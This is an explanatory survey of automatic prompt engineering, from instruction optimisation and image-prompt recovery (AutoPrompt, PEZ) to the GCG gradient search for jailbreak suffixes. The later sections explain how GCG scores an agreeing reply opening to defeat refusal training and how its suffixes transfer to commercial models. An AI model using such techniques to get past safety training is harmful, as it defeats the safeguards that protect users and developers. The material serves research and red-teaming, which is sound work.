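# Automatic prompt engineering for image generation and language-model jailbreaking

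## What automatic prompt engineering is

Automatic prompt engineering uses software to search for a prompt, the input text given to a generative model, that produces a wanted output. A person states a goal and supplies a way to score results. The software then writes candidate prompts, tries them, and keeps the ones that score well. Researchers have used such searches to write task instructions for language models, to find descriptions from which an image model can reproduce a given picture, and to find prompts that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse.

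### Prompts and what they steer

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The developer first adjusts the model to make the actual next token in a large body of text as probable as possible, then tunes it further on human judgments of its answers.

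A text-to-image model takes a prompt and returns a picture. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. Text-to-image models and language models both normally use randomness, so the same prompt can give a different output each time.

An early text-to-image model given the prompt "a party with no cake" may well produce a party with a cake, because those models handle negation poorly and the prompt contains the word "cake". Asking for a party with sandwiches and balloons, without mentioning cake, is more likely to work. The user wants the same picture both times and has to learn from the failed prompt which wording to avoid.

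Language models handle negation better but are sensitive to formatting. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reviews earlier measurements in which changing separators, capitalization or spacing moved accuracy by up to 76 points without changing the prompt's meaning. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports a 30-point shift from changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt.

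Those are extreme cases. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports averages for somewhat newer models over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful word-level change (typos, split or merged words, extra spaces) lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by about 6.5 points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5, at its minimal reasoning setting, by about 9.3. When another language model reworded the questions, GPT-5 lost up to 5.7 points, but Opus 4.5 lost only 0.4, and none of the six open-weight models (models whose learned numbers, or weights, anyone can download) lost more than 1.2. A prompt search is more like rewording than like adding typing errors, so these small losses are a reason not to expect much from synonyms alone. But a search can also add advice, constraints or worked examples, which a paraphrase that must preserve the meaning cannot.

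### Prompt engineering by hand

People have mostly found good prompts by hand. They write a prompt, look at the output, guess what went wrong, and revise. *Automated Black-Box Prompt Engineering for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (He, Robey and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as effective but labour-intensive, because it takes expert knowledge, is sensitive to phrasing, and needs a person involved throughout. An expert might know, for example, that prompts that work well on an image generator are often strings of descriptive phrases rather than sentences, with additions such as "hyper realistic" that people wouldn't normally put in a caption.

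Engineers also have to repeat this work whenever the underlying model changes, even to another size or a newer version of the same model, as *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (Mihindukulasooriya, D'Souza and colleagues, 2025) points out. Tripathi and colleagues ran into this at Tursio, a company whose search product turns questions into database queries. Their prompts passed every regression test on GPT-4-32k, the model they had built on, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The drops were small, but the product makes 33 model calls per query on average, and OpenAI gave only three months' notice before shutting down GPT-4.5-preview. New prompts with explicit formatting rules raised the pass rate on GPT-4.1 to 100%.

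A year later OpenAI gave nearly the opposite advice. Its guide *Using GPT-5.5* recommends that developers moving to the model start with the smallest prompt that does the job, because older prompts often over-specify the steps and the extra detail can add noise. In April 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) highlighted the guide's opening warning that GPT-5.5 is "a new model family to tune for, not a drop-in replacement". With GPT-6 Astra, text outside the prompt can also cause problems. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends auditing every instruction file the model can access, since Astra can be more sensitive to what those files contain.

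A prompt found on one model sometimes also works on another, which is usually called transfer. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a prompt tuned for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku worked so well on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite that neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly beat it. Evidence on how often transfer happens is mixed. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts optimised on chess puzzles for one language model raised accuracy on a different one in 31 of 49 pairings and lowered it in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested system prompts (standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's text) on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Prompts tuned for one model lowered another's accuracy by 1.4% on average. A team changing models therefore has to at least retest its prompts, and redoing them by hand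 each time takes a lot of work.

### The automatic loop

An automatic system runs the same cycle with software in the engineer's place.

1. The proposer produces candidate prompts. It may be a language model, a rule that swaps words, or a calculation on the target model's internals.
2. The target model, whose output the prompt has to steer, produces an output for each candidate.
3. The scorer turns each output into a number.
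4. The update step keeps the better candidates and passes their scores, or the failures behind them, back to the proposer for the next round.

When the budget runs out, the system returns the best prompt seen so far, as in the general framework of *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). Other descriptions divide the process differently. For instance, *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) lists an initial prompt, a proposal step and a search procedure.

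*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) provides an example. The experimenters took 100, 200 or 300 questions with known answers and split them equally into training and validation sets. They ran a base prompt on the training set and collected the questions that the target model got wrong. They then gave the current prompt and those failures to a second language model, the proposer, and instructed it to analyse the failures and write revised prompts without changing the task or the output format. They used accuracy on the validation set to decide which revisions to keep. After at most three rounds, they measured the winning prompt on a separate test set that they had not used in the search, because a prompt selected repeatedly on the same questions may owe some of its score to luck with those questions.

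The general problem fits on one line:

y* = argmax over y of E[ s(x) ], where x ~ G(y)

Here y is a prompt, G is the target model, x is an output that G produces for y, and s(x) is the score of that output. E is the expected value, which is the average score over all the outputs G might return for the same prompt. Argmax selects the prompt with the highest average, called y*.

Published versions of the formula differ mostly in what else they average over. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, average over a set of task examples, since one instruction has to serve many questions. He and colleagues add up scores over several reference pictures. Sadrieh found that a single wording is rarely best or worst for every example, and that the interaction between wording and example accounted for 54% of per-example variability. The formula's y* is therefore a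 compromise, and a different prompt might have done better on many individual questions.

There are too many possible prompts to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. Every practical system samples a tiny fraction of them and returns the best prompt in the sample, which is not guaranteed to be y*.

### One round by hand

Suppose the goal is a picture of a children's party with no cake. The proposer produces three prompts, the target model generates three pictures from each, and the scorer grades every picture from 0 to 10. The scores in this example are invented.

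| Candidate prompt | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a children's party with no cake | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| a children's party, sandwiches and balloons on the table | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| a children's party, paper hats, an empty table | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The second prompt has the highest average score. If the system had drawn only one picture per prompt, the third would have won 9 to 7 by luck, which is why the formula uses an expectation. The update step keeps the sandwiches prompt and gives the proposer all three prompts with their averages. A language-model proposer can infer from these that naming other food helps and mentioning cake hurts. Its next candidates might put fruit on the table or move the party into a garden.

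This single round required nine pictures and nine gradings. To reduce these numbers, He and colleagues generate one picture per candidate during the search and re-score only the leading candidates against all the reference pictures at the end.

### What people still supply

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*, credit these methods with improving prompts "with minimal human oversight". What remains for people to do is short to list, though some of it is hard to do well:

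- A goal, stated precisely enough that someone can tell success from failure.
- A scorer.
- Examples, in most systems. These are questions with known answers for a language task, or reference pictures for an image task. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues gave ten to APE, an early optimiser built on a language model.
- Sometimes a starting prompt. APE needs none, whereas TextGrad, an optimiser that revises prompts in response to written criticism, began in the same experiments from a basic instruction describing the task and the output format.
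- A budget. He and colleagues allowed 40 candidates per image concept, in ten parallel streams of four rounds. TextGrad needs at least two model calls for every training example on every pass through the data, and Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues let it make up to five passes.

The scorer matters most. For questions with known answers, it can be accuracy. Images have no answer key, so a common substitute is CLIP similarity. CLIP is a model with one part that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and another that does the same for text. Its developers trained it on captioned images so that the vectors of an image and its caption point in nearly the same direction, while those of mismatched pairs do not. The similarity of two images, or of an image and a text, is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and a higher number means a closer match.

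CLIP similarity takes little compute and needs no human, but it is coarse. He and colleagues note that this kind of training does little to make CLIP register fine detail, and that one fixed score cannot adapt when a user's priorities change, for example from colour to the main object. They instead use a judge, a language or vision-language model (one that takes pictures as well as text) that scores similarity using written instructions about what counts as similar.

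Because the search optimises for whatever the scorer rewards, it can raise the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. This is called overoptimisation. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, the automatically optimised prompts did well on the basic test set, where they cut errors by making the model decline to answer far more often. The evaluators considered that better behaviour, but accuracy fell on a second set of questions.

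### Access, and prompts without words

The possible search methods depend on how much access the searcher has to the target model. With white-box access, the searcher can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. A gradient shows how much the score would rise or fall if each number in the calculation changed slightly. It points towards better prompts without trial and error, but it is only reliable for small changes, and swapping one word for another is a large change.

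Black-box access means being able only to send inputs and see outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, calls this query access. Most commercial services offer nothing more. Some also return token probabilities, which give a scorer more information than the text alone, but these are not always available. In its GPT-6 guide, OpenAI tells developers not to request them when the model reasons before answering, which always applies to GPT-6 Astra because its reasoning can't be turned off.

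White-box access also allows a prompt with no words in it. A language model converts each token to a vector, called an embedding, before processing it, but it can also process vectors that don't match any real token. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors that gradient descent (repeated small steps in the direction the gradient indicates) has adjusted until the output scores well. Li and colleagues define it as m learnable vectors placed before the embedded input, while the model's weights stay fixed. Because these vectors can take any value, the search is smoother than one over words, and it needs far less computing than retraining the model.

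The drawback is that a soft prompt generally doesn't correspond to any text that a person could read, edit or type into somebody else's model. It works only in the embedding space it came from. *Don't Start Over* (2026) addresses this problem for services that replace their model with one whose vectors have a different length, which makes all their users' personal soft prompts incompatible. It proposes training another small model to translate the old vectors into new ones. Readable prompts can transfer to other models unchanged. In *PromptEvolver* (2026), prompts evolved on the image model FLUX-2-Klein kept their advantage over a baseline on two other image models without further search. However, a prompt made of real tokens may still be unreadable, because a search over the vocabulary can return a string of unrelated fragments.

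### Refusal as something to score

Developers also train chat models to refuse some requests. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the preferred ones more probable, including refusals of harmful requests. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* treats this method as weak assurance for anyone who builds on the model, because the judgments vary between people and contain errors. More fundamentally, the training lowers the probability of unwanted text without making it impossible, so another prompt may raise the probability again.

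A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker diverts a model from a user's task by hiding an instruction in material the model reads for that user, such as a web page or an email. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and reserve "direct prompt injection" for attacks by the user. Red-teaming is attacking a system, usually for its developer, to find its weaknesses before others do.

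All of these goals fit the formula. Let s(x) be 1 if a judge decides that the output x complies with the forbidden request, and 0 if it is a refusal or an evasion. The expected score of a prompt is the probability that it works, and y* is the prompt most likely to work. The proposer, the target model and the update step can stay the same as for the party picture.

The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that success rates for prompt injection fell over time as developers got better at training models to resist attack. But the rate depends heavily on how many tries an attacker gets, and Help Net Security puts it at about 50% for ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would produce that figure. In an automatic search they are not independent, because the search uses the score of each failed attempt to help choose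 the next one.

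## AutoPrompt and PEZ: choosing prompt words by gradient

A searcher with white-box access can use gradients to guide a search over real tokens, as well as to optimize a soft prompt. AutoPrompt used gradients in 2020 to find words that make a language model classify text or complete facts, and PEZ used them in 2023 to find prompts for image models.

### AutoPrompt's search and results

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure the knowledge in a language model before anyone trains it for a particular task. They used BERT and RoBERTa, which are masked language models, meaning they fill in a blank anywhere in a text instead of continuing it. If such a model completes "Obama was born in ___" correctly, it has some record of the fact, but a wrong answer may be due to the prompt's wording. Accuracy with any one prompt is therefore only a lower bound on the model's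 knowledge, and a better prompt raises the bound. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, had already raised it by mining and paraphrasing prompts.

An AutoPrompt prompt consists of the input (a film review, say), a few trigger tokens that stay the same for every input, and a blank. The model's answer is whatever it considers likely in the blank. For sentiment, words such as "marvelous" count as positive and "worse" as negative, and a small classifier picks these answer words automatically. The search for trigger tokens goes as follows:

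1. Fill every trigger position with a placeholder.
2. Run the model on a batch of labelled examples and compute the gradient at one trigger position.
3. Use the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would help there, and shortlist the best 10 to 100.
4. Put each shortlisted token into the prompt, run the model on a separate batch, and keep the token that does best.
5. Repeat, and finally return the prompt that did best on held-out examples.

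The results beat hand-written prompts on every task where Shin and colleagues compared the two. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Model | Hand-written | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 63.2 | 82.3 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | RoBERTa | 85.2 | 91.4 |
| Recalling facts | BERT | 31.1 | 43.3 |
| Completing a fact stated in a supplied sentence | BERT | 69.1 | 90.7 |

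Some of AutoPrompt's gain on sentiment may come from its answer words and not its triggers. The hand-written prompt had one answer word per class, while AutoPrompt could use up to five. In a separate test, going from one to three raised accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights on the task, still did better than AutoPrompt, at 93.5% for BERT and 96.7% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa with AutoPrompt reached 69.3% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, where guessing gives 33.3%. But on two further datasets, neither AutoPrompt nor manual prompts did much better than chance.

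The fact-recall test, LAMA, covers 41 kinds of fact, and AutoPrompt's advantage over hand-written prompts varied a lot between them. Hand-written prompts did better where the relation is easy to put into words. For example, "is the capital of" scored 73.9%, against 40.2% for AutoPrompt. But for the position an athlete plays, the hand-written prompt scored 0.5% and AutoPrompt 41.7%.

Much of AutoPrompt's overall gain on facts came from guessable answers rather than recall, an early case of overoptimisation. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, divided the facts into those that simple or partly erased models could guess using AutoPrompt's training examples and those they couldn't. AutoPrompt raised accuracy from 41.5% to 68.2% on the guessable facts, but only from 24.3% to 26.7% on the others. In the continent questions, the right answer is Antarctica 72% of the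 time, and AutoPrompt's accuracy was 70.4%. Its prompt also placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica. Shin and colleagues had barred proper nouns and correct answers from the triggers to prevent this, but a trigger can favour the most common answer without naming it.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Step 3 is the difficult one because words are discrete, so an embedding moved slightly in the direction of the gradient generally doesn't match any token. Testing every token properly would take one run of the model per vocabulary entry at every position.

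*HotFlip* (2017) had introduced a shortcut for fooling text classifiers with small edits, such as changing one character. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, extended it to short strings that cause errors on almost any input, and AutoPrompt adapted their search. The shortcut treats the loss (a number for how wrong the output is, so lower is better) as a straight slope around the current token:

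change in loss ≈ (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Embeddings in BERT's smaller version have 768 entries, but this example uses two. The old token's embedding is (1, 0), and the gradient there is (0.5, −0.2).

| Candidate | New minus old | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = −0.7 |
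| (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) | −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = −1.2 |

By this estimate, (−1, 1) is the better choice. Once the gradient is known, scoring each further token takes only one such multiplication, and Wallace and colleagues found that scoring the entire vocabulary this way took less computation than running any of their models once.

The real loss is curved, though, and swapping a token moves the embedding a long way. Suppose the true change also includes a term equal to 0.3 times the squared distance from the old embedding. This term has zero slope at the old embedding, so it doesn't affect the gradient there. The squared distances are 2 for (0, 1) and 5 for (−1, 1), so the true changes are −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1 and −1.2 + 1.5 = +0.3. The estimate ranked (−1, 1) first, but that candidate would make the prompt worse, while (0, 1) would improve it slightly. AutoPrompt therefore uses the estimate only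 to make a shortlist, then runs the model on every token in it.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how noisy the estimate is on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. They drew replacement tokens from the 1,024 that the estimate ranked highest and recorded which ones helped. Helpful tokens were spread almost evenly through the ranking, so a high rank was a poor predictor of whether a swap would help at all, though the largest improvements clustered near the top. The estimate also undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. A search method can still use such an estimate well if it tests each token on a long shortlist, but taking the top-ranked token without testing it would often fail.

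### PEZ: a continuous vector that snaps to words

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, got rid of the shortlist. Their method, PEZ, keeps a soft prompt in the background and uses it to choose real tokens:

1. Start with the embeddings of a few random tokens.
2. Project each vector, meaning replace it with the embedding of the nearest real token.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for this projected prompt.
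4. Apply that gradient to the continuous vectors, leaving the projected ones aside.
5. Repeat from step 2. After the last round, project once more and return the tokens.

The fourth step matters most, as a simplified example with single numbers instead of vectors shows. One token is at 0, another is at 1, and the gradient pushes the value up by 0.1 per round. A method that continues from the projected value moves to 0.1 and returns to 0 every round, so the prompt never changes. PEZ keeps the unprojected value, which reaches 0.6 after six rounds. The nearest token is then the one at 1, and the prompt changes. Wen and colleagues took the idea from training networks whose weights can have only a few values, where the same problem occurs. Training a soft prompt to the end and projecting it only once also works poorly, because the nearest real tokens are often far less effective than the vectors.

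For images, PEZ's loss is 1 minus the CLIP similarity between the prompt and a reference picture, so the search never runs the image generator. This works because the generator in these experiments, Stable Diffusion 2, encodes prompts with the same text encoder as the CLIP model that computes the similarity. The search needs much less compute than one that generates a picture for every candidate prompt, but it optimises only a proxy for the generated picture's similarity to the reference.

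Wen and colleagues then took 100 images from each of four collections and, for each image, ran a 3,000-step search for an eight-token prompt. They generated new images from these prompts and measured their similarity to the originals with a larger CLIP model that the search had not used.

| Method | Tokens | Web images | Everyday photos | Celebrity portraits | AI art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
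| AutoPrompt variant | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

CLIP Interrogator writes a caption with a separate captioning model and adds phrases from a bank of over 100,000 artist names and prompt-writers' expressions. PEZ came close to it with about a tenth of the tokens and without a phrase bank, and beat it on faces, for which the bank has few words. CLIP Interrogator did much worse when cut to eight tokens, though that may be a harsh test for a tool that begins with a full caption. PEZ's lead over the AutoPrompt variant is under 0.01 throughout the table. That variant follows the gradient and projects after every step, whereas the original AutoPrompt tests a shortlist. The table therefore supports PEZ as a way to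 get short image prompts without a phrase bank, but is weak evidence on whether it searches better than the original AutoPrompt.

The soft prompts' low scores suggest that a lower loss doesn't always mean a more similar image. Their vectors could take any value and so match CLIP's embedding of the picture very closely, yet in all four collections they produced images less similar to the originals than PEZ's real tokens did. Prompt length had a similar but milder effect, as longer prompts kept lowering the loss but the images stopped improving at around 16 tokens.

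On text tasks, restricting prompts to real tokens clearly lowered accuracy. When GPT-2 Large sorted news stories by topic, it reached 77% with PEZ prompts and 93% with a soft prompt. But PEZ prompts, unlike soft prompts, could be reused on other models. Sentiment prompts found on GPT-2 Large raised the accuracy of the larger OPT-6.7B from 58.7% to 72.4%. Both methods were weak as attacks on a chat model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports 25% success for AutoPrompt and no exact matches for PEZ.

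### Why the prompts are unreadable, and why they work

AutoPrompt's best trigger for sentiment on RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". PEZ's prompt for a picture of a campfire under the stars contained "campfire" and "milkyway" along with fragments that aren't words, and other prompts included emojis.

Neither search rewards grammar, because the loss depends only on the model's answer or on the CLIP match. Since very few possible token sequences are sentences, the searches almost always produce nonsense. Adding a penalty for improbable text has not helped much. Wen and colleagues used a light penalty in their text experiments, which slightly improved transfer on average, but the prompts still weren't coherent English. When Cardoso and colleagues tried heavier penalties, the search did worse, and human raters found the prompts no easier to interpret.

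It is less clear why a model trained on ordinary text responds so well to such strings. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) found that a string containing "Antarctica", an equals sign and word fragments worked better than a sensible English prompt at getting the model OPT-1.3b to name the continent where a place is located. The paper suggested, based on differences in the model's internal processing, that language models have accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural text. The word "Antarctica" alone might explain a good part of this string's advantage if the paper's test questions were as lopsided as LAMA's.

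In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied six models and concluded that models process nonsense much as they process other text, reacting strongly to a few relevant words. The last token of a machine-made prompt is often intelligible and strongly affects what follows, and experts shown a prompt can reliably pick out the tokens that matter most. Some alterations to the prompts also had similar effects on natural text. AutoPrompt's trigger for athletes' positions fits this explanation well, since it includes "striker", "baseman" and "defensive". These findings make the evidence for a separate pathway look somewhat weaker, although it's still unclear what the remaining fragments contribute.

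A prompt of this kind is therefore a poor explanation of the model's behaviour, even when some of its words make sense. It shows that a certain input produces a certain output, but not whether the model recalled a fact, guessed the most common answer or used a clue in a name. Zhong and colleagues concluded that anyone with white-box access might as well use soft prompts, which scored higher and were hardly more difficult to interpret. Image prompts are somewhat more informative, because CLIP matches text to image content and a word like "campfire" names something in the picture.

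### Where gradient search went

Researchers now largely use language models, rather than gradients, to propose task instructions. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes gradient-tuned embeddings as the first wave, followed by methods that search in natural language because the resulting prompts are readable and the search needs only black-box access. *LatentPrompt* (2025) notes that AutoPrompt needs gradients and was demonstrated mainly on small models such as BERT, which limits its use on large models behind a commercial interface. These arguments concern convenience and access, and don't show that a language model finds higher-scoring prompts than a gradient method would on the same open-weight model.

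In later "textual gradient" methods, a language model criticizes a prompt and then revises it to address the criticism, without computing any derivatives. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that these methods often improve performance, but that the gradient analogy does not accurately explain how they behave.

Researchers still use real gradient search when they have the weights and don't need a readable prompt. Cardoso and colleagues use it for interpretability, searching for the text that most strongly activates a chosen direction inside Gemma 2 2B to learn what that direction represents. They need a fast method because each direction requires its own search. Even gibberish can be informative here, since the more strongly a prompt activated the direction, the better human raters could recognise the pattern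 behind it.

Finding image prompts has become a minor use of these methods. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) released a toolkit of 17 token-search methods, including PEZ, and recommended it for auditing, interpreting and red-teaming models. As a small proof of concept, they repeated PEZ's image task on Stable Diffusion 2.1 using GCG, a jailbreaking method descended from AutoPrompt, and found prompts that produced images faithful to the originals.

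## GCG: the same gradient search turned against safety training

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box search for jailbreaks that they describe as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. GCG takes a request that the target model would normally refuse and adds a suffix, a short run of tokens. The search leaves the request unchanged and replaces the suffix's tokens one at a time, using gradients to find promising swaps, as AutoPrompt does with its trigger tokens. GCG differs from AutoPrompt in its loss function and in which token positions it searches for the next swap.

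### Scoring the start of an answer

AutoPrompt's loss is low when the model gives the correct answer, but a harmful request has no single correct answer. Zou and colleagues could have written out one complete answer and searched for a suffix that made it probable. However, the model might have been more likely to comply in other words, and the suffix would have suited only that request. They instead score just the opening of the answer, using an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request:

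loss = −log p(opening | request + suffix)

Here p is the probability that the model starts its answer with exactly that opening. It is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given all the text before it. As an invented example, suppose the opening has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.8 and 0.9 when there is no suffix. Their product is 0.0072 and the loss is 4.9. If a suffix raises the first probability to 0.5, the product becomes 0.36 and the loss falls to 1.0. Without the suffix, nearly all of the loss comes from the first token, where the model starts to agree or refuse.

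The method relies on the model being less likely to refuse once its answer has started with agreement. The opening restates the request because the model could otherwise agree to something harmless after the suffix changed the subject.

Like the CLIP similarity in PEZ, this loss is a proxy. The search can compute the probability of the opening in a single run of the model, without generating and grading a full answer for every candidate. But a model can start by agreeing and then write nothing harmful, so someone still has to judge the full answers after the search.

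### Searching every position

In each round, AutoPrompt picks one position and tests a shortlist of tokens there. GCG uses the same linear estimate to make a shortlist for every position, tests a random sample of swaps from all the shortlists, and keeps the swap that lowers the loss most.

Suppose a suffix has five positions and only one of them currently has a helpful swap. AutoPrompt tests one position per round, so it gains nothing in a round when it tests any of the other four. GCG runs about a fifth of its tests on the useful position every round, although it may miss the helpful swap because it tests fewer tokens there than AutoPrompt would. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests per round and found that testing every position, a seemingly minor change, made a surprisingly large difference.

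### Results against AutoPrompt and PEZ

Zou and colleagues also built a benchmark, AdvBench, with two kinds of test. In the first, the attack succeeds only if the model outputs a given harmful string exactly, so scoring requires no judgment. In the second, the attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request. They attacked two small open-weight chat models, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives attack success rates, the percentage of strings or requests on which the attack worked.

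| Test | Target model | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | Vicuna | 0 | 25 | 88 |
| Exact string | Llama-2 | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Request, with its own suffix | Vicuna | 11 | 95 | 99 |
| Request, with its own suffix | Llama-2 | 0 | 45 | 56 |
| New requests, one shared suffix | Vicuna | 3 | 98 | 98 |
| New requests, one shared suffix | Llama-2 | 1 | 35 | 84 |

Zou and colleagues optimised a shared suffix on 25 requests at once, then tested it on 100 others. With the new objective, AutoPrompt's search from 2020 did as well as GCG's on Vicuna in this test, so the older search was already enough to jailbreak a weakly protected model. The new search mattered much more on Llama-2 and for producing exact strings. Stricter judges have since given GCG lower scores, but that doesn't affect the exact-string results.

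PEZ's failure is more surprising, since it had slightly outperformed an AutoPrompt variant at finding image prompts. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) generated pictures from 100 existing prompts and used several methods to search for prompts that would reproduce them. PEZ's prompts also gave pictures closer to the originals than GCG's did, and PEZ took much less time. GCG did about as well as a random search that used no gradients. An ordinary captioning model, which doesn't search, roughly matched PEZ.

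GCG nevertheless reached a slightly higher CLIP similarity than PEZ in the same experiment. It was the better optimiser on both tasks, but its higher score on images didn't produce better pictures, which is another case of overoptimisation. Williams and colleagues don't explain why PEZ had almost no success as an attack. One possible reason is that each relevant word raises CLIP similarity a little, so an approximate search is good enough for images, whereas forcing a language model to begin its reply with exact words depends on how the tokens work in combination. GCG tests each combination before accepting it, while PEZ follows the gradient without testing. Image prompting and jailbreaking use largely the same techniques, but a method's results on images are a poor guide to how well it works as an attack.

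### Transfer to closed models

GCG needs gradients, so it can't run directly on a commercial model whose weights are secret. Zou and colleagues therefore optimised suffixes on Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco, and sent them to closed models with 388 new requests. They summarise the results as success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. Their detailed results, in percent, vary more than that:

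| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of several suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row counts a request as a success if any of the suffixes worked. The headline figures for PaLM-2 and Claude come from that row, but the 84% doesn't match any of the detailed results, and GPT-4's best rate was 46.9%. The rate for PaLM-2 is somewhat inflated compared with the others, because Zou and colleagues checked eight answers per prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. The 2.1% applies only to Claude 2; Claude 1 complied with almost half the requests.

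A longer search didn't always help. In one run, transfer to closed models improved during the first half and then declined, even though the loss on the open models never went back up. The suffix was probably overfitting to the open models it was optimised on.

Zou and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5 and may give it the same weaknesses. They add that Claude's chat interface seemed to filter some prompts before the model saw them. They also suspect that models trained on similar text will share some weaknesses even without such copying, since the suffixes sometimes worked even on models trained quite differently.

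Later work supports the first explanation. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, trained open models to imitate the harmless answers of a model from a different family. Jailbreaks then transferred better from the trained models to the model they imitated, even though the training data included none of that model's answers to harmful requests.

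Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Transfer was also inconsistent across 13 open models. Suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco had no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Gemma-7B, which were trained on preferences between answers, but worked better on several models trained only to imitate good answers. Suffixes didn't transfer even between Llama-2-7B-Chat and its larger version. Preference training can't fully explain these results, because GPT-3.5 had it too and was still easy to attack. GPT-3.5's resemblance to Vicuna is a better explanation for its vulnerability.

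Similarity between models seems to help predict transfer within a model family, but not between families. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared how models represent harmful prompts internally. Within a family, models with more similar representations showed more GCG transfer (a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). Between families the correlation was −0.34, so something else must explain much of the transfer there.

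How well a suffix transfers may depend partly on how strongly it suppresses refusal. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four open models. They computed each model's refusal direction, the average difference between its internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. The suffixes that transferred best were mostly those that pushed the activations furthest from refusal. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether the same suffix worked on both, and some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

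### The first defences

By September 2023, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, had tested four defences against GCG.

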